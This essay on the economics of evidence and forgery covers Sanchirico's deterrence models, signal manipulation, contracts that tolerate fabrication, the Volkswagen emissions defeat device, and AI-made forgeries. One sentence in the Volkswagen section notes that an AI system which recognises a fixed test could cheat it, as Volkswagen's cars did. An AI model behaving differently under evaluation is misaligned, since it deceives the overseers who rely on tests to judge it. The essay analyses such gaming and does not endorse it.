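People differ in how easily they can improve their evidence, and forgers and honest parties without records are extreme cases. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which determines how much it costs them to do more than that. When the stakes rise, or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. The paper applies this to credit scores, school tests and web searches.

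Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a simple formula for the score that an observer sees:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is the natural action, *γ* is gaming ability, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate, and *β* is how much the person's reward rises with each point of the score. The formula comes from a choice like the one Sanchirico's firm makes at the hearing. Exaggerating by *b* costs the person *b*²/(2*mγ*), so each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last. She stops when the next bit would cost as much as it adds to her reward, at *b* = *mβγ*.

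Suppose two factories deserve scores of 5 and 4 for upkeep, but the worse one is better at gaming, with abilities of 1 and 3 respectively. With *m* at 1 and little depending on the score (*β* = 0.2), the factories score 5.2 and 4.6, which is the right order. With *β* at 1, they score 6 and 7, and the worse factory comes out ahead. This cannot happen in Spence's job market, because applicants differ in only one respect and schooling always costs the better ones less.

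Frankel and Kartik advise the decision maker to respond less strongly to the score than the data seem to justify. To see why, suppose that natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1 in the population, with *m* still at 1. The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the decision maker's estimate and the true natural action.

| How strongly the decision responds to the score (*β*) | Share of the variation in scores due to natural action | Average squared error |
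|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Before people have any reason to game the score, each extra point reflects one point of natural action, so a naive decision maker sets *β* at 1. People then game the score so much that she does as badly as if she had ignored it. If she keeps adjusting her rule to fit the new data, she settles at about 0.68, where the rule matches the data it produces. She does best at 0.59. The scores at that setting are accurate enough to justify a stronger response of 0.74, but if she raises *β* to that level, people will game more and the scores will become less accurate. So, like Sanchirico's regulator, she has to commit to her rule in advance.

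This advice needs care when applied to hearings. Frankel and Kartik's decision maker wants to estimate something that people already have, and she doesn't mind what they spend on gaming, whereas a regulator wants to change what people do. A weaker response to evidence can help a regulator judge firms more accurately but give them less reason to behave well. In Sanchirico's main example, a weaker response means a smaller fine, and cutting the fine from $130,000 to $110,000 would lead the firm to stop complying.

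*Muddled Information* also has a result that applies more easily to evidence. Showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. If customers and insurers start to rely on a certificate that a factory prepares for its regulator, the factory has more to gain from a good certificate, and the regulator may learn less from it.

Gaming can also undermine a measure over time. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies someone, such as an investor, who watches a noisy measure of performance and decides when to end the relationship. The person being watched knows his own quality and can secretly boost the measure at a cost. Ekmekci and colleagues find that a spike in expected performance often precedes the end, and that too much transparency can hinder learning. As both sides become extremely patient,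 the observer learns nothing useful from the measure, even though boosting it is costly.

### Contracts that invite fabrication

Sanchirico and Triantis (2004) argue in *Evidence Arbitrage* that the two parties to a contract may do better with rules that lead one of them to fabricate evidence than with a court that false evidence cannot fool. In their model, a buyer and seller agree in advance how much the seller will pay for each amount of evidence that the buyer can present of a broken promise. They want to give the seller a strong reason to perform while spending as little as possible on evidence.

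In the example, the buyer may have no evidence of breach, or a low, medium or high amount. Presenting each level she really has costs her $1, and inventing each further level costs $2. Bad luck may produce some evidence of breach even when a careful seller has performed. The parties compare two payment schedules. Under the gradual schedule, the seller pays slightly less than $2 for each level of evidence, so the buyer never gains by inventing a level. Under the threshold schedule, the seller pays slightly less than $5 for high evidence and nothing for less.

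| Evidence the buyer really has | Chance if the seller performed | Chance if she didn't | Gradual: payment | Gradual: cost of evidence | Threshold: payment | Threshold: cost of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Low | 15.5% | 20% | $2 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | $4 | $2 | $5 | $4 |
| High | 1% | 10% | $6 | $3 | $5 | $3 |

Under the threshold schedule, a buyer with medium evidence spends $2 presenting it and $2 inventing the rest, and collects almost $5. A buyer with low evidence would have to spend $5, so she gives up. The court then sees the same high evidence from medium-evidence and high-evidence buyers, and learns less than it would under the gradual schedule.

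Yet the seller has just as much reason to perform, because failing to perform raises her expected payment by $1.35 under either schedule. The threshold schedule also costs less to run: if one seller in ten fails to perform, the parties can expect to spend about 21 cents on evidence, compared with about 29 cents under the gradual schedule. Low evidence is the most common kind, but it is a weak sign of whether the seller performed, since it turns up almost as often when she did as when she didn't. The threshold schedule saves the cost of presenting it and concentrates the payments on medium and high evidence, which are rare and much more likely after a breach. Inventing one level of evidence in those rare cases costs less than proving a low level every time it occurs.

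Sanchirico and Triantis note that the parties do best without fabrication if a seller who performs never leaves any evidence of breach, or if true evidence costs nothing to present. Their result also depends on the cost gap. The threshold works because a buyer with no evidence would have to spend $6 inventing three levels to collect $5. If inventing evidence were free, every buyer would collect the $5, and the seller would have no reason to perform.

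*Evidentiary Arbitrage* (Sanchirico and Triantis, 2008) assumes that the parties can dictate what a court will award for each body of evidence. Few contracts go that far, and a judge or jury normally decides how much weight to give a witness. Still, the argument may explain why courts tolerate some exaggeration from people who already have a fairly good case. It doesn't help a court facing someone who can invent the whole case with little money or effort.

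### Volkswagen's emissions test

For several years, Volkswagen produced false evidence that some of its diesel cars met US emissions standards. To sell a model in the US, a car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the car has to pass emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel cars that detected a test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, at up to 40 times the standard.

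The software detected emissions tests because the test procedure was fixed. According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it used steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. These readings closely matched the published federal test procedure. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that Volkswagen later told regulators the cars had a second calibration, a separate set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

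In about 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not both satisfy customers and meet the stricter US emissions standards. Complying would have made the car less appealing to customers, so the engineers had a reason to use software that let them pass the test without changing the car in that way.

In Sanchirico's terms, the evidence was a passing test result and the primary activity was how the car ran on the road. A cheating car had the same controls as a compliant one and passed by running them during the test. Faking the evidence added only the cost of the software, which the company could copy into every car. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, so even if the software had cost $59 million to develop, it would have added only $100 per car. If a maker saves more than that by not running the controls on the road, no fine for failing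 the test can make it comply, because its cheating cars would still pass.

Outsiders exposed the scheme by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels. The road and laboratory results did not match. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the researchers' analysis with prompting the official investigation. In September 2015 the EPA and the California board demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the devices. Routine checks on cars already in use had revealed no problem, and the EPA's own checks covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

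Road measurement makes cheating expensive again if the car's software cannot detect when a trip is being measured. To pass, the car then has to run its emission controls on every trip, as the law requires, so false evidence costs the maker as much as compliance would. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. Any fixed test, including a test of an AI system, is open to the same kind of cheating if its subject can recognise it.

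The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion, about $7,300 per car in total. But the penalty depended on somebody finding out. A company that put the chance of exposure at one in fifty would have expected to pay about $146 per car.

### Documents, images and recordings made by AI

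Volkswagen needed engineers to design its deception, but generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, reduces the skill that many other forgeries require. A factory that has fitted a new filter can photograph it for almost nothing, while a factory that hasn't used to have to stage the scene or pay a skilled retoucher. That expense was the entire difference in cost between the honest photograph and the false one. If software can produce a convincing picture for a few cents, the difference disappears, and a regulator who relies on the photograph alone can no longer influence what factories do.

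Other parts of a forgery are still difficult. The picture has to agree with the supplier's invoices, the bank's records and the memories of the people who work there, and somebody may have to swear in court to having taken it. Easy forgery therefore does the most harm where an official decides on a single document or image and questions nobody. A true picture still has an advantage where a court can ask for the original file, the phone it came from and the person who held the phone, because all three already exist.

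AI can also narrow the cost gap between false and honest evidence by making honest evidence more expensive. Once everyone knows that recordings are easy to fake, a party can dismiss a genuine one as a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person or event. The honest side then has to pay for an expert or find more witnesses to show that the recording is real.

American rule-makers have treated AI forgery separately from the reliability of AI analysis. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to output that a party offers as machine-generated without calling an expert, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed. The proposal was not aimed at forgery, since a forger presents a fake recording as an ordinary one.

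The same advisory committee also drafted an addition to Rule 901, which governs how a party shows that an item is what she claims it is. At present she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree with her. Under the draft, an opponent would first have to offer evidence that AI had fabricated the item. The party presenting it would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

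The draft would raise the cost of a fake only after a successful challenge, and honest parties would face the same demand for proof. Whether this widened the cost gap would depend on how much more easily honest parties could meet the demand than forgers could. Someone who recorded a real conversation on her phone could hand over the phone, but someone who received a genuine recording from a stranger might have no better proof than a forger.

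## Whether the decision maker has to learn the truth

Courts already give up some truth for other goals. American law protects what clients tell their lawyers, generally bars arguments that a person acted badly because he has a bad character, and lets a judge exclude evidence that would take up too much time. Sanchirico argues that a hearing can induce good conduct even when the decision maker learns nothing from the evidence about what anybody did. He notes that lawyers and economists have still assumed that deterrence requires truth, on the reasoning that a court that never finds out who was careful might as well toss a coin.

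### The same evidence from everyone

With the $130,000 fine in his main example, a firm that complied presents the evidence, and a firm that didn't comply pays the fine. Economists call this separation, because parties who behaved differently present different evidence. The review board can tell from the evidence which firms complied.

Suppose the regulator raises the fine to $150,000. A firm that complied still spends $20,000 on evidence. A firm that did not comply now spends $140,000 on false evidence, because that is $10,000 less than the fine. Both firms present the same evidence and neither pays anything to the state. This is called pooling, and the board learns nothing from the evidence. Yet the hearing costs the non-compliant firm $120,000 more than the compliant one, and since compliance costs only $100,000, the firm complies.

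The punishment here is the expense of preparing the false case. The board never sees that expense, but the firm anticipates it when deciding whether to comply.

In Spence's job market, pooling is a failure because the employer wants to know which applicants are productive. What they spent on schooling doesn't directly concern him. A regulator who wants to influence conduct, by contrast, cares about the total each firm loses at the hearing, since that loss influences the firm, and doesn't need to know what any particular firm did.

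One could object that the board does know the truth, since every firm in the example complies. Sanchirico replies that the board would know this from how the regulator set the fine, before reading any evidence. He adds that the board can be so sure only because he assumes all firms are identical.

He then drops that assumption. Some firms can comply for $100,000 and others only for $125,000, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Evidence costs both kinds $20,000 after compliance and $140,000 without it. With a fine of $150,000, their total costs are:

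| Cost of compliance | Total cost if the firm complies | Total cost if it does not | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 | Yes |
| $125,000 | $145,000 | $140,000 | No |

All the firms present the same evidence, so the board knows that some of them complied but not which. The state may still get the result it wants. If compliance prevented $122,000 of harm to a factory's neighbours, it would be worthwhile at a cost of $100,000 but not at $125,000. The regulator would have induced the right firms to comply without finding out which ones they were.

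### Proposition 2

Sanchirico's Proposition 2 extends the result to any number of actions and to chance events. If the available evidence is rich enough, the regulator can induce any action with a liability schedule under which the firm presents the same evidence regardless of what it did and what chance events followed, such as a flood that destroyed its records.

The choice of evidence is "rich enough" if, for any list of costs, one for each circumstance, some piece of evidence has exactly those costs. No real hearing offers such a choice, but Sanchirico says the condition is much stronger than necessary and that weaker ones are more cumbersome to state. In the main example, one suitable piece of evidence is enough.

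In the proof, the regulator chooses a single piece of evidence, *ê*. A firm that presents *ê* pays no fine, and a firm that presents anything else pays a fine *K*, which is larger than the cost of *ê* in any circumstance. Every firm therefore presents *ê* and avoids the fine, so it bears only the cost of its conduct and the average cost of *ê* after that conduct. The firm takes the action the regulator wants if *ê* meets the condition in Lemma 2, under which any other action adds at least as much to the average cost of *ê* as it saves the firm. Some *ê* meets this condition if the evidence is rich enough.

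The condition in Lemma 2 was necessary but not sufficient, because a cheating firm might do better with a weaker case. With *K* set so high, a weaker case is never worthwhile, so the condition is also sufficient.

Pooling therefore requires a larger threat than separation. In the main example, a fine of $120,000 is enough to make firms comply, but they pool only if the fine exceeds $140,000, which is more than a firm with $130,000 in assets can pay.

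### Becker's limit on errors

Becker's model, in which the state detects crime imperfectly, does need some truth. Sanchirico illustrates this with a crime that is worth $10,000 to the criminal and a fine that cannot exceed $100,000. Let *p* be the chance that a court acquits a guilty person and *q* the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Someone who commits the crime expects to pay (1 − *p*) × $100,000, and someone who does not expects to pay *q* × $100,000. Committing the crime therefore raises the expected fine by:

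$100,000 × (1 − *p* − *q*)

Suppose a crime gains the offender $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. To deter the crime, committing it must raise the expected fine by at least $10,000, so the two error rates together cannot exceed 90 percent. A court that acquits half of the guilty and convicts 30 percent of the innocent is inaccurate, but it still deters the crime because committing it raises the expected fine by $20,000. If the court acquits 60 percent of the guilty and convicts 35 percent of the innocent, the increase is only $5,000, and the crime is profitable. If it tosses a coin, the error rates add up to 100 percent and committing the crime does not change the expected fine.

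The board in the pooling example clears every firm. Its error rate would be 100 percent for non-compliant firms and is zero for compliant ones. Because the two rates add up to 100 percent, such a board could not deter anyone in Becker's model, which counts only the fine. It does deter firms in Sanchirico's model, because preparing its case would cost a non-compliant firm $120,000 more.

### When learning more costs less

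In Becker's model, the state pays for more accurate detection because deterrence may require it. In Sanchirico's model, the regulator doesn't need accuracy to deter, but the cheapest liability schedule usually produces some separation anyway.

Consider again the flood that destroys a compliant firm's records one time in ten, so that its evidence costs $140,000 instead of $20,000. A fine of $150,000 makes even the flooded firm present the evidence, whereas a fine of $135,000 makes it pay the fine:

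| Fine | What a flooded firm does | Average spending on evidence by a compliant firm | Saving from compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Spends $140,000 on evidence | $32,000 | $108,000 |
| $135,000 | Pays $135,000 to the state | $18,000 | $103,500 |

Firms comply under both schedules, but the lower fine saves $14,000 in evidence costs per firm. Sanchirico's general argument is that when a schedule leads everyone to present the same evidence, the regulator can lower the fine to just below the highest cost of producing it. Firms facing that cost then pay the fine instead and are about as well off as before, and society no longer bears the cost of their evidence.

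The board can now tell flooded firms from the rest. But all of these firms complied, so it has learned only which ones lost their records. Separation can therefore save money without revealing who behaved well.

Suppose the two kinds of firm are equally common and there are no floods. At a fine of $150,000, firms with the lower compliance cost spend $20,000 each on evidence and the others spend $140,000, an average of $80,000. At $130,000, the firms with the higher compliance cost pay the fine instead, and average spending on evidence falls to $10,000. The same firms comply as before, but the board can now tell which ones they are.

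Sanchirico's Proposition 4 limits how much the evidence will reveal under the cheapest schedule. It assumes that each circumstance multiplies the cost of every piece of evidence by a single factor, so that a flooded firm might pay seven times the usual cost for anything it presents. The cheapest schedule then uses no more different pieces of evidence than there are actions to choose from. With two actions and ten possible states, there are twenty circumstances, but the board will see at most two different pieces of evidence. The two pieces don't have to point to different actions, since the same action may be the most likely explanation of both.

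Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, reaches a related conclusion about damages without assuming that anyone lies. Suppose a careless driver is equally likely to injure someone who will lose $20,000 in earnings or someone who will lose $180,000, and cannot know in advance which. If the court charges $100,000 in every case, he expects to pay the same as if it calculated each victim's loss exactly, so he drives the same way. Paying experts to find the exact figure therefore does not improve deterrence. Accuracy can improve conduct when the person acting can foresee the loss, as a supplier may when it considers breaking a contract with a customer it knows well.

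### Deciding about something that already exists

The hearings discussed so far serve only to influence how people behave beforehand. Kaplow contrasts them with hearings that decide whether a party may do something it proposes, such as practising a profession, merging two companies or selling a new drug. He argues that the truth about the case at hand is central to this second kind of decision.

He compares the official's decision to a doctor's choice of treatment. A doctor needs more certainty to recommend brain surgery than vitamin pills. Similarly, the official weighs the probability that the proposal is harmful, multiplied by the net harm it would do, against the probability that it is harmless, multiplied by its benefit. The decision depends on more than the probability of harm, but the official still needs to estimate that probability, and pooled evidence does not refine the estimate.

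In a hypothetical example, a hundred companies have each finished a product and apply for approval, which is worth $150,000 in profit to each. Ninety could make their product safe for $100,000 and ten for $125,000. Evidence of safety costs $20,000 if the product is safe and $140,000 if it is not. The profit takes the place of the fine, and the companies behave like the two kinds of firm above. Ninety make their products safe, ten do not, and all submit the same evidence. Each safe product brings the public a net gain of $1 million, and each unsafe one a net loss of $20 million.

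| Agency's decision | Gain from safe products | Loss from unsafe products | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | $90 million | $200 million | −$110 million |
| Refuse all | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve only the safe ones | $90 million | $0 | $90 million |

The prospect of the hearing has led ninety companies to make their products safe. But reading a product's file doesn't change the agency's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe, which stays at 10 percent. With these stakes, the agency should approve a product only if that chance is below one in twenty-one, or about 4.8 percent. Its best decision is therefore to refuse them all, and the public loses ninety safe products.

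Companies also have no reason to spend money on safety if they expect the agency to refuse everyone, because the evidence then earns them nothing. A board that only imposes fines can keep its promise to clear every firm that presents the evidence, because clearing a firm does no further harm. An approval rewards the company but also puts the product on the market, where it could do harm.

If approval were worth only $130,000, the ten companies with unsafe products would not apply, because faking the evidence would cost them more than they could gain. The agency could then approve all ninety applications. But the value of approval depends on the market, which the agency usually does not control. The larger the profit, the more companies will find it worthwhile to fake the evidence.

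Many real decisions have both purposes. Kaplow's example is drug approval, which determines whether patients get a drug and also affects what companies spend on research. He concludes that designing such a system requires combining the two analyses.

### Victims, the innocent and public trust

Courts also compensate people who have been hurt. With the $150,000 fine, a non-compliant firm spends $140,000 on false evidence, and the neighbour whose well it polluted receives nothing. With the $130,000 fine, the firm pays it, and the state could give the money to the neighbour.

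Kaplow agrees that accuracy can matter for compensation. An uninsured victim who might lose a little or a lot would rather have each loss covered exactly than receive the average every time, because money is worth more to her after a large loss. The value of accuracy is what she would pay to avoid that risk, and it shrinks if she has insurance. But this is a reason to find out how badly she was hurt, not whether the defendant was careless, since she needs the money either way. Kaplow also describes a case in which accuracy about the cause is harmful. A company's chemical makes some people ill, and others get the same illness by chance. If the company pays the same total either way, he argues, it is better for all of them to receive part of their losses than for some to recover everything and others nothing.

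Sanchirico does not discuss compensation in this article, but his model suggests a reply. Adding the same sum to every payment leaves incentives unchanged, so the state could charge every firm the same levy, whatever evidence it presents, and pay victims from the proceeds. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the wrongdoer in particular should pay the victim, because careful firms would pay the same levy as careless ones.

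The flood example raises a different objection. Every firm in it complies, so when the fine is $135,000, every firm that pays it is innocent. Raising the fine to $150,000 avoids this, but a flooded firm must then spend $140,000 to prove the truth.

Kaplow offers a partial defence. He imagines a legal system that deters almost all harmful acts and rarely punishes harmless ones. Few guilty people come to court, so most of the few people it punishes may be innocent. He contrasts it with a town that hands out parking tickets at random and decides every appeal by tossing a coin. Nobody pays the meter, because paying doesn't reduce the risk of a ticket, so everyone the town punishes is guilty. The town's system would therefore rate far better than the first if we judged them by the share of punishments that fall on innocent people.

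The defence shows that this share is a poor measure, but it does not help the firm that lost its records. Protecting that firm also does not always mean seeking more truth. *Aim or preference?*, an article on the criminal process, describes a judge who demands very strong proof to limit the risk of convicting the innocent. She must then acquit many defendants who are probably guilty, so her verdicts are correct less often than they would be if she aimed only at the truth.

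Kaplow also counts the harmless activity that people give up for fear of the courts. In the flood example, a compliant firm expects to lose about $32,000 at the hearing under either fine, so a useful business that would earn less than that after paying for compliance will close. Sanchirico's model does not cover this because it assumes that the firm is in business. He could again answer by changing every payment equally, this time by having the state give each firm $32,000 for attending. That would cover the average loss, although a flooded firm would still lose more than $100,000.

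A hearing that accepts the same proof from honest and dishonest firms, and clears them all, may also look like a sham. Kaplow says that people who regard the legal system as legitimate may be more willing to obey the law, cooperate with the police and bring their disputes to court. He is unsure how much that legitimacy depends on finding the truth. Random damage awards would appal the public, but workers' compensation already uses fixed tables of damages, and a system that deters harm at a reasonable cost may earn trust. He thinks some efficient rules are too hard to explain to the public. Pooling is probably one of them, since an official would have to tell angry residents that the cost of lying had already punished the factory she had just cleared.

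Accurate verdicts can also restrain officials. Kaplow notes that if verdicts had to match the facts, a government could not convict its opponents on false charges. But a long and expensive case can ruin even an opponent who wins it. Sanchirico's hearings carry the same danger, because an official who can demand costly proof can hurt a firm without finding against it.

Some people value truth in court for its own sake. If knowing that verdicts are true makes them feel better, Kaplow counts that as a benefit like any other. He rejects giving truth any weight beyond its effects on people's well-being, because this would sometimes mean choosing a system that left everyone worse off. Someone who believes that a false verdict wrongs a person, even if it harms nobody, will disagree. Sanchirico does not need to settle this, since he claims only that deterrence does not require the court to find the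 truth.

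## How demanding the required proof should be

The regulator in Sanchirico's model chooses what evidence to ask for and how large a fine to set. It could ask a factory for only its maintenance log, or also for ten witnesses and a report from an outside engineer. The longer list makes lying harder, but honest firms also have to pay for everything on it.

### Why the hardest evidence to fake is rarely the best

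Perfect evidence would be impossibly expensive to produce unless the claim were true. Sanchirico credits Kathy Spier with a way to add lying to the omission models. A party may lie, but only by producing perfect evidence for the false claim, which it can never afford. Sanchirico doubts that such evidence exists, and argues that a regulator who had it would usually do better with evidence that is easier to fake.

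In his main example, the evidence costs $20,000 after compliance and $140,000 without it. Suppose the regulator could instead ask for evidence that costs $20,001 after compliance and $140 trillion without it. Either kind makes the firm comply if the fine is large enough. Compliance costs $100,000, so widening the cost gap beyond that doesn't change what the firm does. The near-perfect evidence therefore costs every honest firm an extra dollar without benefiting the public.

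Sanchirico concedes that signalling theory itself doesn't make near-perfect evidence more expensive for honest parties. If it cost them only $2, the regulator should use it. He expects it to cost them more because of how people build a case. A case usually consists of several witnesses and documents, and the usual way to make it more convincing is to add another. Suppose each piece costs a compliant firm $10,000 and a non-compliant firm $100,000:

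| Pieces required | Cost after compliance | Cost without compliance | Cost gap | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | None |
| 2 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $270,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 | $140,000 |

One piece of evidence is too weak to make compliance worthwhile, but two are enough. A third adds $10,000 to every honest firm's costs without changing its conduct. Sanchirico adds up the costs of the pieces, but his argument holds as long as two pieces cost an honest firm more than one.

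His everyday example is a driving licence. To issue a new one, a licensing office typically asks for a passport and the expired licence. It could also ask for several witnesses and a DNA test, which would make impersonation harder but would burden every honest driver too.

In the table, even two pieces are more than the regulator needs. If it could ask for one piece and a ninth of another, an honest firm would pay $11,111 and a dishonest one $111,111, a gap of exactly $100,000. Sanchirico's Proposition 3 generalises this. It assumes that a party can always trim its evidence to save a little money, for example by coaching a witness for one minute less, and can present no evidence at all.

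Suppose the cheapest schedule that induces action *i* has the firm present a certain case in state *s*. Then in at least one other circumstance, presenting the same case costs at most this much more:

[*a*(*i*) − *a*(1)] / *p*(*s*)

Here *a*(*i*) − *a*(1) is the extra cost of the action the regulator wants over the cheapest one, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state. If the case cost more than the bound in every other circumstance, the regulator could trim it slightly and its cost there would still exceed the bound. The regulator could then set the reward for the trimmed case equal to the lowest cost of producing it in any other circumstance, so nobody in those circumstances would gain by faking it. A firm that took action *i* and ended up in state *s* would make a profit larger than the bound, and that profit times *p*(*s*) exceeds the extra cost of action *i*. The trimmed case would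 therefore induce the same conduct for less money, so the original was not the cheapest.

Without chance events, the bound in the main example is $100,000. The evidence in that example has a gap of $120,000, so it is more demanding than it needs to be if the firm can trim it. Trimming both costs by a sixth, to $16,667 and $116,667, would reduce the gap to $100,000.

The bound is higher when an honest firm may lack the evidence by chance. If such a firm has a usable witness only one time in ten, the bound is $1 million, because rare evidence has to bring a large reward when it does turn up. In such cases, Proposition 3 also does not guarantee that a firm that misbehaved could fake the evidence for that amount, because the "other circumstance" may be that of a compliant firm with bad luck.

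Stacking changes which evidence the regulator should prefer. If it must take each piece whole, it needs one with a large enough gap in dollars. If it can add and trim pieces, it should look for the widest gap per dollar of honest cost. The evidence in the main example has a gap of $6 for each dollar an honest firm spends, and the $10,000 pieces have a gap of $9. To produce a gap of $100,000, an honest firm would spend $16,667 on the first kind of evidence and $11,111 on the second.

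If the regulator trims the gap to the minimum and forgery then becomes slightly cheaper, every firm stops complying. Suppose that would cost society $50,000 per firm. The $140 trillion evidence is then worth the extra dollar if there is more than a one in 50,000 chance that forgers will close the gap in the ordinary evidence. A $10,000 piece is worth adding only if that chance is above one in five and the piece would prevent the loss. Sanchirico is right that more proof is not always better, but a regulator who is unsure about forgers' costs has reason to demand more than Sanchirico's minimum.

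### Higher stakes need costlier evidence

Sanchirico's 2000 article relates the cost of proof to the size of the incentive the hearing has to create. When care cost $10, the court had to use the evidence that cost a careful driver $2, because the difference between what the 50-cent evidence cost careless and careful drivers was too small. If care cost only $5, the $2 evidence would still work with a fine of $7, but the court could use the 50-cent evidence instead.

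Evidence that can create a large difference in what a driver loses at the hearing can always create a smaller one if the fine is lowered. The cheapest way to create a large difference therefore costs at least as much as the cheapest way to create a small one, and often costs more. Sanchirico reports that this also holds when there are chance events and more than two levels of care.

The same reasoning applies when an agency wants to deter companies from seeking approval for unsafe products. Suppose each piece of evidence again costs $10,000 if the product is safe and $100,000 if it isn't. If approval is worth $150,000, requiring two pieces is enough. If it is worth $1 million, the agency must require eleven, and each honest applicant pays $110,000 instead of $20,000.

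Private contracts face the same limit. *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability* (Bull 2008) examines how the cost of evidence limits what parties can verify. If a seller saves $100,000 by breaking a promise, and the available proof costs only $90,000 more to fake than to produce honestly, no damages clause based on that proof alone will make her keep the promise. The parties could require a second piece of proof, but if that brings the total cost of proof to $20,000 and the promise is worth only $15,000 to them, they are better off leaving the promise out of the contract.

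### Interested parties or disinterested witnesses

Courts can spend less on proof if they get information from people with less to gain from lying. Sanchirico describes how this could work even with the plaintiff's testimony. If the law did not require the plaintiff to receive exactly what the defendant pays, the court could let each side's testimony affect only what the other side pays or receives, so neither would gain by lying.

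In ordinary lawsuits, the plaintiff receives what the defendant pays, but the court can still let the plaintiff's testimony determine how demanding the defendant's proof must be. Suppose a well-placed defendant can produce one case for $2 and a harder one for $13, and must pay the plaintiff $13.50 if she doesn't produce the case the court asks for. She will produce whichever case the court requires and pay the plaintiff nothing, so the court's choice doesn't affect how much he receives. Yet his testimony can raise her costs by $11. In practice, a plaintiff might use that threat to extract a settlement, which Sanchirico's example doesn't allow for.

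Sanchirico works out how often an observer would have to come to court in an example where a driver can be careless, cautious or extremely careful, and the state wants her to be cautious. The observer sees an accident, sees good driving, or sees nothing that points either way:

| | Careless | Cautious | Extremely careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's own cost | $60 | $100 | $120 |
| Chance that the observer sees an accident | 70% | 35% | 10% |
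| Chance that he sees nothing telling | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that he sees good driving | 10% | 35% | 50% |

Suppose he comes to court only after accidents. The fine for an accident must be at least $114 to make caution cheaper than carelessness, but any fine above $80 makes extreme care cheaper than caution, so no single fine makes caution the cheapest choice. If he also comes when he has seen nothing informative, the court can charge the driver, for example, $240 for an accident and $420 for an uninformative report. Her total expected cost is then $310 if she is cautious and $312 if she is careless or extremely careful. The $420 charge discourages extreme care because that is when an uninformative report is most likely.

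The court can manage with fewer hearings if it also asks the driver for proof. Suppose the observer comes only after accidents, and the driver then owes $100 unless she presents exonerating evidence. The evidence costs her $100 if events left her well placed to get it and $200 if they didn't, and the court refunds just under $100 to anyone who presents it. A cautious driver has an accident and is well placed 15 percent of the time, while in this example the other two kinds of driver never have an accident and are well placed. The extra reward therefore goes only to cautious drivers and is enough to make caution the best choice.

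Let *F* be each person's cost of attending court, and suppose the court adjusts its payments so that attendance doesn't affect how anyone drives. If the court relies on the observer alone, two people attend 65 percent of the time, at an average cost of 1.3*F*. If it also asks the driver for evidence, they attend 35 percent of the time, and the cost is 0.7*F* plus $15 for the evidence. The two methods cost the same when *F* is $25. Above that, asking for evidence is cheaper.

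When all costs rise together, the court can sometimes switch to evidence for which the difference in cost between lying and telling the truth used to be too small. It cannot offset the cost of attendance in this way, because fewer hearings mean less information. Sanchirico proves that when attendance becomes more expensive, the cheapest arrangement has no more hearings than before and spends at least as much on evidence at each of them.

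Sanchirico tests this against the history of English juries. From the twelfth century until perhaps the early fifteenth, jurors were local freemen who already knew about the dispute or investigated it themselves. By the sixteenth century they were closer to today's jurors, who know nothing about the case beforehand. The law required six jurors from the immediate neighbourhood in the thirteenth century, four in the fifteenth and two in the sixteenth, and Parliament dropped the requirement in 1705. Sanchirico suggests that as labour became more productive, it cost more to take people with local knowledge away from their work, and courts turned to evidence from the parties instead. Between 1555 and 1565, courts gained the power to compel witnesses to testify, and perjury became a statutory offence.

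Until at least 1750, the common-law courts barred parties from testifying and from presenting documents they had written themselves, which is awkward for this explanation. Parliament lifted these restrictions only in 1843 and 1851, so the courts had stopped using jurors as witnesses long before they made full use of the parties. Sanchirico answers that the legal system may have responded to rising costs partly by enforcing less, and that people may have taken more cases to the Chancellor's court, which gave parties more freedom to prove their own claims.

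Both answers are possible, but the theory would have fitted a quick change to party evidence as well as a slow one, so the slow change gives it little support. Sanchirico has no figures for what jurors' time or parties' evidence cost. He claims only that cost was one of the pressures on English law, not that the law evolved towards the best system. The fall in the number of neighbours on juries fits that claim well, though other causes could also explain it.

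### When demanding more care costs less to enforce

In Becker's model, more deterrence costs the state more. Once fines are as high as they can go, the state can encourage greater care only by catching more offenders, so it should settle for less care than it would want if enforcement were free. Sanchirico argues that the opposite tends to be true when the evidence comes from the parties.

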